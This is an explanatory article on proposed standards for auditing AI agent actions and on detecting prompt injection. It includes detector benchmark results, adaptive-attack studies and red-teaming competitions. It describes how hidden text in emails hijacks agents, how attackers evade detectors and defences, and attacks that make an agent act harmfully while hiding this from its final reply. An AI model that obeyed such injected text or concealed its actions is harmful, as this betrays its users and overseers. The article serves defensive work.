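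The September version of the draft also lets each agent keep its own store of records and send copies to the agent it is dealing with. This would be cheaper than paying an outside service but, according to the draft, requires more trust in the companies under review.

### From a declined request to San Francisco

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft charter of May 2026 planned documents in four areas:

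| Subject | Intended status |
|---|---|
| Architecture: roles, trust and flows of data | Informational |
| Fields and meaning of the records | Standards track |
| Extensions to protocols such as HTTP and OAuth | Standards track |
| Advice on deployment, including privacy | Informational or best current practice |

The charter excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks. The September draft also suggested an optional query interface, which would let an auditor search different companies' stores in the same way.

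In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a BoF session that could lead to a working group and named Pam Dingle of Microsoft as a third proponent. The request was declined on 6 July, shortly before the Vienna meeting, according to the IETF's page *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The May draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), used a restaurant booking as its consumer example. The September draft replaced it with the flight, which makes a stronger case for a shared format because three companies could each be at fault.

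AUDIT got its BoF at IETF 127, which ran from 14 to 20 November in San Francisco. The agenda was 90 minutes long, including 30 for open discussion of the scope and charter, and presentations of particular solutions were not allowed. Jonathan Rosenberg, who had helped start agentproto, was due to present the case for end users, and Warren Kumari was due to present the case for companies that set up cloud services. The IETF does not appear to have published minutes or a decision on a working group by early December.

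Other formats already overlap with AUDIT. A reply in the mailing list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* pointed to a draft called Governance Audit Record. The Agentic AI Foundation's *CHAP* describes a protocol for recording human approvals, overrides and handoffs alongside MCP. If the manager's approval is recorded in one format and the resulting tool call in another, someone will have to write software to join them.

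### OpenTelemetry's names for the same events

OpenTelemetry's approach starts inside a single company. Its software divides a task into spans, each of which is one step with a start, an end and a link to the step that caused it. The project also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for what a span contains. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page lists those for AI, including:

| Field | Meaning |
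|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent, and which version of it |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of step, such as `invoke_agent` or `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | What the agent sent to a tool and got back |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The chat history given to the model |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | How much text the model received, counted in tokens |

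If the office manager's agent had recorded `gen_ai.input.messages`, an investigator could find the supplier's email, including its white text, in the step before the strange invitation. None of the AI fields records who authorised that invitation or what limits they set. AUDIT would add this information.

None of these AI fields is stable yet. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they were still marked "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026), which makes a database for monitoring data, lists AI changes in five successive releases:

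| Release | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| 1.38 | Evaluation results and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | Document retrieval and cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflows, reasoning tokens and a new rule for naming tool-call steps |

Some of these changes were useful corrections. Earlier versions recorded each chat message as a separate event, and Greptime explains that this produced so many events in long conversations that searching them was painful.

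OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells the makers of monitoring tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier to keep sending the same names by default and offer the newest ones as a setting. This keeps customers' charts and alerts working, but it also means two companies can follow OpenTelemetry and use different names. An investigator who searches both companies' records for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss every entry that uses `gen_ai.system`. A renamed field in a log does not stop a booking the way a changed field in a tool call can, so the mismatch may go unnoticed until an investigation. The old names also remain in stored records for as long as those records are kept.

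MCP's maintainers deprecated the protocol's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, probably for practical reasons. With the old feature, a server sends the client messages with a severity level and contents in whatever form the server's programmer chose. The calendar company's records therefore end up with whichever agent called it, and different servers can use different fields. With OpenTelemetry, the company can send its MCP records to the system that monitors the rest of its software. OpenTelemetry's general format for traces and logs is stable, so the records will still arrive if the names of the AI-specific fields change again, but developers who switch now may have to rename those fields later.

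### What a shared format leaves undecided

A specification can define which fields a record must have, how one record refers to another, and how to check a record's signature. A conformance test could send a task through three agents and verify that every record has the right parent.

The meaning of the limits is harder to standardise. In the draft's sample delegation record, the only constraint is an expiry time. If the traveller's agent writes `max_price` and the agency's software looks for `budget`, both records can be valid, yet a program can still fail to detect that the order broke the limit.

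A shared record format does not define what counts as suspicious or require anyone to check the records. An agent that sends 200 invitations in an hour may be malfunctioning or organising a conference. The traveller will probably complain about a 2,900-dollar ticket, but an office manager may never notice one extra guest on a meeting. Regulators may fill part of this gap. Ladner (2026), in *Wer KI-Agenten einsetzt, muss ihr Handeln gegenüber der Aufsicht belegen können*, reports on a paper in which international data-protection authorities tell companies what inspectors will look for, including a unique identity for each agent.

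The agent's own account may also be untrue. AUDIT would allow records to include a model's written reasoning where the model's maker exposes it, but that text can leave out what influenced the model. A service's record of the request it received is better evidence of what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to keep honest records, or of operators who collude in every role, and does not make the model behave well.

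### Whether an audit is a wiretap

In RFC 2804, the IETF declined to consider requirements for wiretapping. One reason it gave was that designing for wiretapping would make protocols more complex and therefore less secure. The RFC defines wiretapping narrowly, as when a third party deliberately targets a communication and receives it without the sender or any recipient knowing, even though the sender expected it to stay private.

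An audit that the traveller, the agency and the airline have all agreed to does not meet that definition, because the parties make the records themselves and nobody secretly copies their traffic. Users would also know about the audit, but they would not have known about the static keys proposed for banks' data centres.

RFC 7258, written by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig in 2014, is a bigger problem for AUDIT. It treats pervasive monitoring, the widespread and often covert collection of content or metadata, as an attack on users' privacy, whatever the collector's motive. Designers are expected to be able to explain how they considered that attack. A store that linked millions of people's tasks across companies would be valuable to an intelligence agency even if every company had joined willingly. The September draft discusses privacy at length but cites neither RFC, and a working group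 would need to address both.

Consent is also less complete than it looks. The supplier who emailed the office manager did not agree to have the message copied into the agent maker's records. The airline could refuse to deal with agents that do not send audit information, leaving the traveller with little choice but to consent. For consent to be meaningful, people would at least need to know who can read the records and for how long, and be able to refuse linking when a task does not require it.

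After the San Francisco meeting, Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) raised the related concern that an instruction to an agent can reveal more about a person than their browsing does. Visits to airline websites suggest that someone is planning a trip, but an instruction to an agent can also reveal that they have a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer does not know about. Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

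The draft offers several protections. Companies can put only a fingerprint of a conversation in a transparency log, use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. They can also replace the list of earlier participants at a company's boundary with a code that only the originating company can look up. Each of these protections gives someone the power to obstruct an investigation. If only the booking agency can look up the code and it is also the likely culprit, the traveller needs a regulator or a court to make it cooperate. Encrypting the identifier for an independent auditor avoids relying on the agency, provided the companies can agree on an auditor.

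### Trade secrets, storage and monitoring companies

Businesses have their own reasons to object. If the airline could read R2, it would learn that the traveller would pay 400 dollars, and it would have no reason to offer a 250-dollar fare. The airline should therefore receive proof that the agency may place an order, while the traveller's side keeps the price limit private unless there is a dispute. Even with their contents hidden, linked records show how many companies took part in a job and how they were connected. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that people already use similar tracing data to profile accounts and conduct reconnaissance before an attack.

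Storage costs can also grow faster than the number of messages. `gen_ai.input.messages` contains the history given to the model, so a company that records it at every step stores the early messages again and again. If each of 50 steps adds 2 kilobytes to the history, the total is:

2 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550 kilobytes

Storing each message once would take 100 kilobytes. OpenTelemetry lets tools shorten or filter this field, and warns that it is likely to contain personal information. To save space, a record could instead refer to one stored copy by its fingerprint, but the investigator couldn't read the message if someone had deleted that copy. As with DNSSEC, the first companies to keep linkable records would take on these burdens before their partners could match them.

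Monitoring companies employ many of OpenTelemetry's contributors, so they may shape the fields around what they can sell. Five of the current AI fields count tokens, which helps customers control spending, and none covers authorisation. This is weak evidence that the companies are steering the standard for their own benefit, because engineers who run agents also want token counts, and a common format makes it easier for customers to change suppliers. Stronger evidence would be a monitoring company blocking an authorisation field that its customers had asked for. AUDIT also has interested parties. Birkholz co-wrote the IETF designs for attestation and transparency logs that the proposal treats as its standard choices. He knows them well, but a working group should still test whether a small booking agency could manage with signed records alone.

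## What can be standardised about detecting prompt injection

Records like AUDIT's help an investigator trace a strange invitation after an agent has sent it, whereas injection detection should stop the agent from sending it. Companies could try to agree on a common detector, or only on the information around it, such as a label showing that an email came from a stranger. The choice depends largely on how quickly attackers can make each obsolete.

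### Checking incoming text and outgoing actions

An agent's maker can put a detector between the tools and the model. When the agent fetches the supplier's email, a small classifier scores the text from 0 to 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the agent discards the email or asks the manager about it. The classifier is trained on examples of harmless and malicious text, without a written definition of an attack, and gives high scores to text that resembles the malicious examples. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

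A detector can also check the tool calls the model proposes. The manager asked the agent to book meetings, so an invitation to the supplier makes sense, but adding an unknown address to every meeting that week does not. This check can work without recognising the attacker's wording, but the detector must infer what the manager wanted. That is hard when the harmful action resembles the task. For example, an agent sorting an inbox has good reason to mark emails as read, and an attacker may want it to do the same to a message about a contract deadline.

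Anthropic uses both checks in Claude Code, its programming agent, so that an attack has to get past each of them.

A classifier becomes less useful over time if nobody updates it with new examples, because attackers can reword a message until it passes and then reuse the wording. Browser makers had the same problem with their script filters.

A detector may fail on unfamiliar material even when attackers don't adapt. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on three collections of harmless and malicious text. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate the output of an agent's tools, while BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then measured how many attacks it caught.

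| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, though not the attacks that Liu used in the test. A buyer who saw only the BIPIA results would have chosen a detector that missed almost all the attacks in AgentDojo.

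### What happened when attackers could adapt

Liu used fixed attacks, so a determined attacker should do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could revise their attempts. These attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

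Four of the twelve defences were detectors that classify text. An automated attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%.

These conditions favoured the attackers, because the automated attacker saw the detector's score after each attempt. Someone emailing a stranger's agent usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

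Another contest tested the models themselves. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with several AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

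Participants could read the agent's conversation before they wrote an attack, which few real attackers can do. An earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran for UK AISI had a similar overall success rate (62,000 of 1.8 million attempts) but used different models and tasks.

The newest models resist known attacks much better. In a 2026 test built from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their injection detectors.

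Anthropic measured the effect of its detectors separately, using an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models on the same 40 programming tasks. The attacker had 200 attempts at each task.

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts without detectors | With detectors | Tasks broken at least once without detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
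| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the detectors stopped more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once on nearly half of the tasks. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless" because an attacker needs only one success. If each of 100 attempts independently had a 1% chance of passing the filter, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a filter is still useful because many attackers will not try 100 times and a second check may catch what gets through.

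### Why most alarms may be false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a mail company scans 1,000,000 messages and one in 10,000 contains an attack. If its detector catches 82% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, roughly Horizon-Labs' rates on AgentDojo, it will catch 82 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- Attacks: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100
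- Attacks caught: 100 × 0.82 = 82
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 82 ÷ (82 + 9,999) = 0.8%

Only about one alarm in 123 is real. If the company discarded every flagged message, it would lose 9,999 genuine emails to stop 82 attacks, and 18 attacks would still get through. If it asked users about each flagged message, they would soon learn to click "continue".

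The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and on the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the detection rate at 82%, although in practice a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

| Attacks per million messages | Real alarms, if 1% of harmless messages are flagged | Real alarms, if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 89% |

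The lowest rate comes from the web, where *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 9,676 pages with injected instructions among 1.2 billion web addresses. The search covered only known phrases, so the true number is probably higher. Attackers may also target email more heavily than web pages.

The highest rate is close to a figure from the security company Check Point. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that Check Point's detections of prompt injection approached 1% of all the prompts it observed by May 2026. However, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would produce about the same figure even if there were no attacks.

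Some detectors may wrongly flag fewer than 1% of harmless outputs. At its normal threshold, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless outputs that Liu took from AgentDojo, though with a sample that small, the true rate could still be almost 0.9%. Others did much worse. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the same outputs, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. It would have stopped about 60% of the tasks.

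### How email divided the work

Email companies have fought spammers for decades but have standardised only part of their defence. Three specifications help a receiving company check where a message came from.

| Specification | What it does |
|---|---|
| SPF (2006) | A domain's owner lists the servers that may send its mail |
| DKIM (2007) | The sender's server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature |
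| DMARC (2015) | The owner tells receivers what to do if neither check confirms the domain in the "From" address, and can ask for reports |

These rules can stay much the same for years because a signature either matches or it doesn't. Large implementers still decided how much the rules mattered. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring all three from bulk email senders, which gave those senders a strong reason to comply.

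None of the three specifications detects spam, because a spammer can register a domain and sign every message correctly. Mail companies use their own private filters for that and update them, often daily, as spammers change their wording. The IETF did standardise how some information about spam is reported. A 2008 RFC defines a scale from 1 to 10 for how likely a message is to be spam, but each filter calculates the score in its own way. A 2010 RFC defines a format for passing on users' complaints.

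The comparison with spam is imperfect because a person can delete spam they find in their inbox, but an agent may act on a malicious email before anyone sees it. Agents therefore need limits on their actions as well as a filter. The same division of work still applies because five possible subjects for a standard would have to change at very different speeds. The intervals below are rough estimates.

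| Subject | How often it must change | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for where text came from | Every few years | MCP's maintainers, or the IETF if several protocols share them |
| Limits on actions | The language for rules every few years, each company's own rules whenever its work changes | MCP's maintainers or the IETF for the language, each company for its rules |
| Format for reporting attempts | The main fields every few years, the list of attack types about once a year | The IETF, with agent makers and security companies |
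| Shared tests | The method about once a year, the attacks every few months | Government institutes and independent testers |
| The detector | Every few days or weeks | Each supplier |

### Labels for where text came from

The mail company could attach a label to each message it gives an agent. This invented example uses the result of the DKIM check:

```
{"text": "Could we meet on Thursday at three?",
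 "origin": "outside_sender",
 "sender_domain": "supplier.example",
 "domain_verified": true}
```

Ordinary software can read the label and apply a rule to it, however persuasive the email is. But marking text does not secure the model. Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting, a defence that marks text to help the model tell the user's instructions from outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

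A label can also help a detector. Sheltron, one of the detectors Liu tested, accepts a label for a text's source. When Liu labelled the τ-bench texts as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. But when Liu fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%, Sheltron caught slightly more attacks on τ-bench with the specific label and fewer on AgentDojo.

MCP already lets a server attach a hint about whether a tool deals with outside sources. The hint covers the whole tool, so a mail tool would have the same hint for a colleague's message and a stranger's. Under MCP, clients should also treat a hint as untrusted unless they trust the server that sent it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, recommends treating outside content as untrusted, but that advice does not include a common label for companies to use.

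Labels would most often be lost or wrong after text is forwarded or summarised. If the manager forwards the supplier's email to a colleague, the new message comes from inside the office but still contains an outsider's words. The agent might also summarise the email in its notes and read them a week later, when the label is gone. A specification would have to require anything derived from outside text to keep the label. Over time, the label might then cover almost everything the agent knows, and a rule based on it would block ordinary work.

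Email authentication also had trouble with forwarding. In 2014, Yahoo told other companies to reject mail that claimed to come from Yahoo but failed authentication. Mailing lists often alter messages before passing them on, so receivers rejected genuine messages that Yahoo users had sent to those lists.

### Limits after reading untrusted text

A limit restricts what the agent may do once it has read labelled text. One example is the calendar company's rule against inviting outsiders after the agent has read a stranger's email, which could allow the invitation if the manager approves. A specification would cover only the language for writing such rules, as with Content Security Policy. Dziemian and colleagues favour this kind of defence, partly because one family of very similar attacks worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models, so improving one model would not have removed the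 weakness.

MCP provides some of the parts, including a way for servers to ask the user questions, and its guidance has long recommended that a person be able to refuse a tool call. But it has no common way to express a rule such as "after reading this kind of text, do not take that kind of action". A company can enforce such a rule within its own agent, but the calendar company cannot apply it to another maker's agent unless that agent reports what it has read. A compromised agent's report might be false, so the software around the model would have to add this information.

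Limits also don't stop harmful actions that look like ordinary work. A rule about outside guests would not stop an agent from marking the contract email as read. A stricter rule could require approval for that too, but the manager would then spend the morning approving routine actions.

Approval is weak protection if what the user approved can change. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs used a malicious MCP server to misuse a messaging tool that the user had already approved. A rule should therefore check the details of each action, even when the user has already approved the tool.

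### A format for reporting attempts

A common report format could let the mail company warn other companies about an attack. Each report would need to record when and where the detector found the suspicious text, which version of the detector found it, the score and threshold, what the agent did next, and whether a person confirmed the attack. Companies would also need to share the total number of messages scanned, because a count of 10,000 alarms is hard to interpret without it.

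The last two details would make published figures much easier to interpret. When Google searched an archive of the public web for suspicious phrases, most matches were harmless, and many came from articles about prompt injection. After further checks, Google found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed that about half of their matches were real injections. A company that counted every match as an attack could report a very different trend.

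The format would also need agreed categories. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were instructions to AI systems not to use a site's content. A publisher may see such an instruction as a legitimate notice, while an agent's maker may see it as an attempt to control its product. Putting these instructions in the same category as attempted theft would make the web look more dangerous than it is.

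AUDIT would be a natural place to report a suspected injection, since an investigator needs to connect the suspicious text to the agent's later actions, but its draft has no record type for one. The IETF's email complaint format is another model for such reports.

If a report of a prompt injection includes the original message, such as one from a supplier, it may reveal private business information, and a security team's own agent might read the hidden instruction and follow it. Attackers could also send thousands of false reports to make companies block a competitor. Reports should normally include only a fingerprint of the message and a category, with the full text available separately to people who need it.

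### Shared tests

A test with fixed questions soon becomes poor evidence because suppliers train on it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* therefore argues that security tests have to keep changing. Gray Swan has followed this approach, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the competition in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. In November, Reflection was sponsoring a three-week public contest with other AI companies, with prizes for attacks on agents as companies actually deploy them.

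The method for testing prompt injection detectors can change more slowly than the attacks. Liu recommends testing detectors on the output of an agent's own tools, reporting the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, counting how many tasks false alarms stop, and checking what the detector was trained on. A standard could require all of this without specifying particular attacks.

The standard should also require suppliers to report the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A supplier could otherwise advertise any of these figures without saying how many attempts it covers.

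Models can also rank differently in different tests. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's best model against Gray Swan's fixed collection of attacks, but Sonnet 5 did far better against the automated attacker. Both results could be right, since the two tests covered different tasks, but a single published score would hide the difference in ranking.

Testers make mistakes and have their own interests. Gray Swan found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had been using extended reasoning. AI companies help pay for Gray Swan's competitions, and Anthropic uses its attack software. Anthropic leaves out results for models that participants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. That is a fair reason, but it would be better to publish those results with an explanation, since a company could otherwise leave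 out a model just because it did badly.

CAISI and UK AISI are well placed to check the method. CAISI helped design the analysis of the competition, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes developing security tests to inform protocols. Their involvement would not remove every conflict of interest, because governments also want their own countries' companies to succeed.

### Whether everyone should use the same detector

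A common detector would make comparison easy and might be cheap for small companies. It would also let an attacker practise on one copy and then use what worked against everyone else who runs it. Attackers can already practise on several good detectors that are free to download, but a standard that required one of them would let each successful attack work against more systems.

Keeping a defence's design secret offers limited protection. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which compares two runs of the same agent. Their automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

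Using different products may also provide less variety than it appears. Liu found that PIGuard and InjecGuard gave identical scores on every text, so a company that installed both would gain nothing from the second. In the Gray Swan tests, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on other companies' models 44% to 81% of the time. That result concerns models, but many detectors are also language models and may share weaknesses for similar reasons.

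The problem with private detectors is that buyers cannot tell whether they work. Liu could not include commercial detectors offered only as online services. A supplier can advertise that its product catches 95% of attacks without mentioning that it also blocks half of its customers' legitimate work.

Shared tests can solve much of this problem without a shared detector. Virus Bulletin, a testing organisation, has for years compared commercial spam filters by giving them the same mix of spam and genuine mail, without requiring suppliers to reveal their methods. Agent companies could test injection detectors the same way and agree on what a detector's score means. For example, a supplier could state the false-alarm rate on a customer's own messages at each score threshold. The manager's agent could then treat a score from one mail company much like a score from another.

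The specification should not include the detector itself, just as Content Security Policy did not include browser filters. A detector might need an update within a week, and no standards body works that fast. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called it an "unresolved problem" in June. If Gavish and Fogel are right, a mandatory detector would soon be one that attackers had learned to avoid, and companies would still have to run it.

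### Who should see the attacks

Better tests and detectors need examples of attacks that worked, but publishing those examples also helps attackers. After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers gave different groups different material:

| Group | What it received |
|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | All the competition data |
| Participating AI companies | Attacks on their own models and on models with public weights |
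| Everyone else | The testing software and 95 attacks on one Qwen model |

The organisers chose those 95 attacks because none of them had worked on a model whose weights were private. This reduced the risk but withheld the examples from which outside researchers could have learned most, since attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked widely on others, while attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. The organisers offer to run the full test for others on request. An earlier competition was more open. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes adding its participants' attacks to open benchmarks as they arrived.

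Security researchers often publish a software flaw after its maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for prompt injection, because there may be no complete fix and the same attack may work on a dozen companies' products. But keeping every attack sample private would give the largest AI companies an advantage. A calendar company or a small agent maker also needs samples to test its products, and may not be able to afford to sponsor a competition to collect attacks.

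As a reasonable compromise, CAISI and UK AISI could give full samples to any organisation that shows it can protect them, whether or not it paid for the competition. They could publish the categories and counts immediately, then release each sample publicly once new tests show that it no longer works on products in common use. Some samples might stay private for years. The institutes would also have to explain refusals, or access could depend on having the right contacts.

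Adding more samples does not always improve a detector. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study. A sharing scheme should therefore group near-copies and reward people for finding new kinds of attack.

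Detection also depends on the text around an attack. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Sharing only a list of malicious sentences would therefore be of limited use, but the full email around a sentence may contain a customer's private information. Companies could put the attack into an invented email of the same form, then check that the attack still works before sharing the email.
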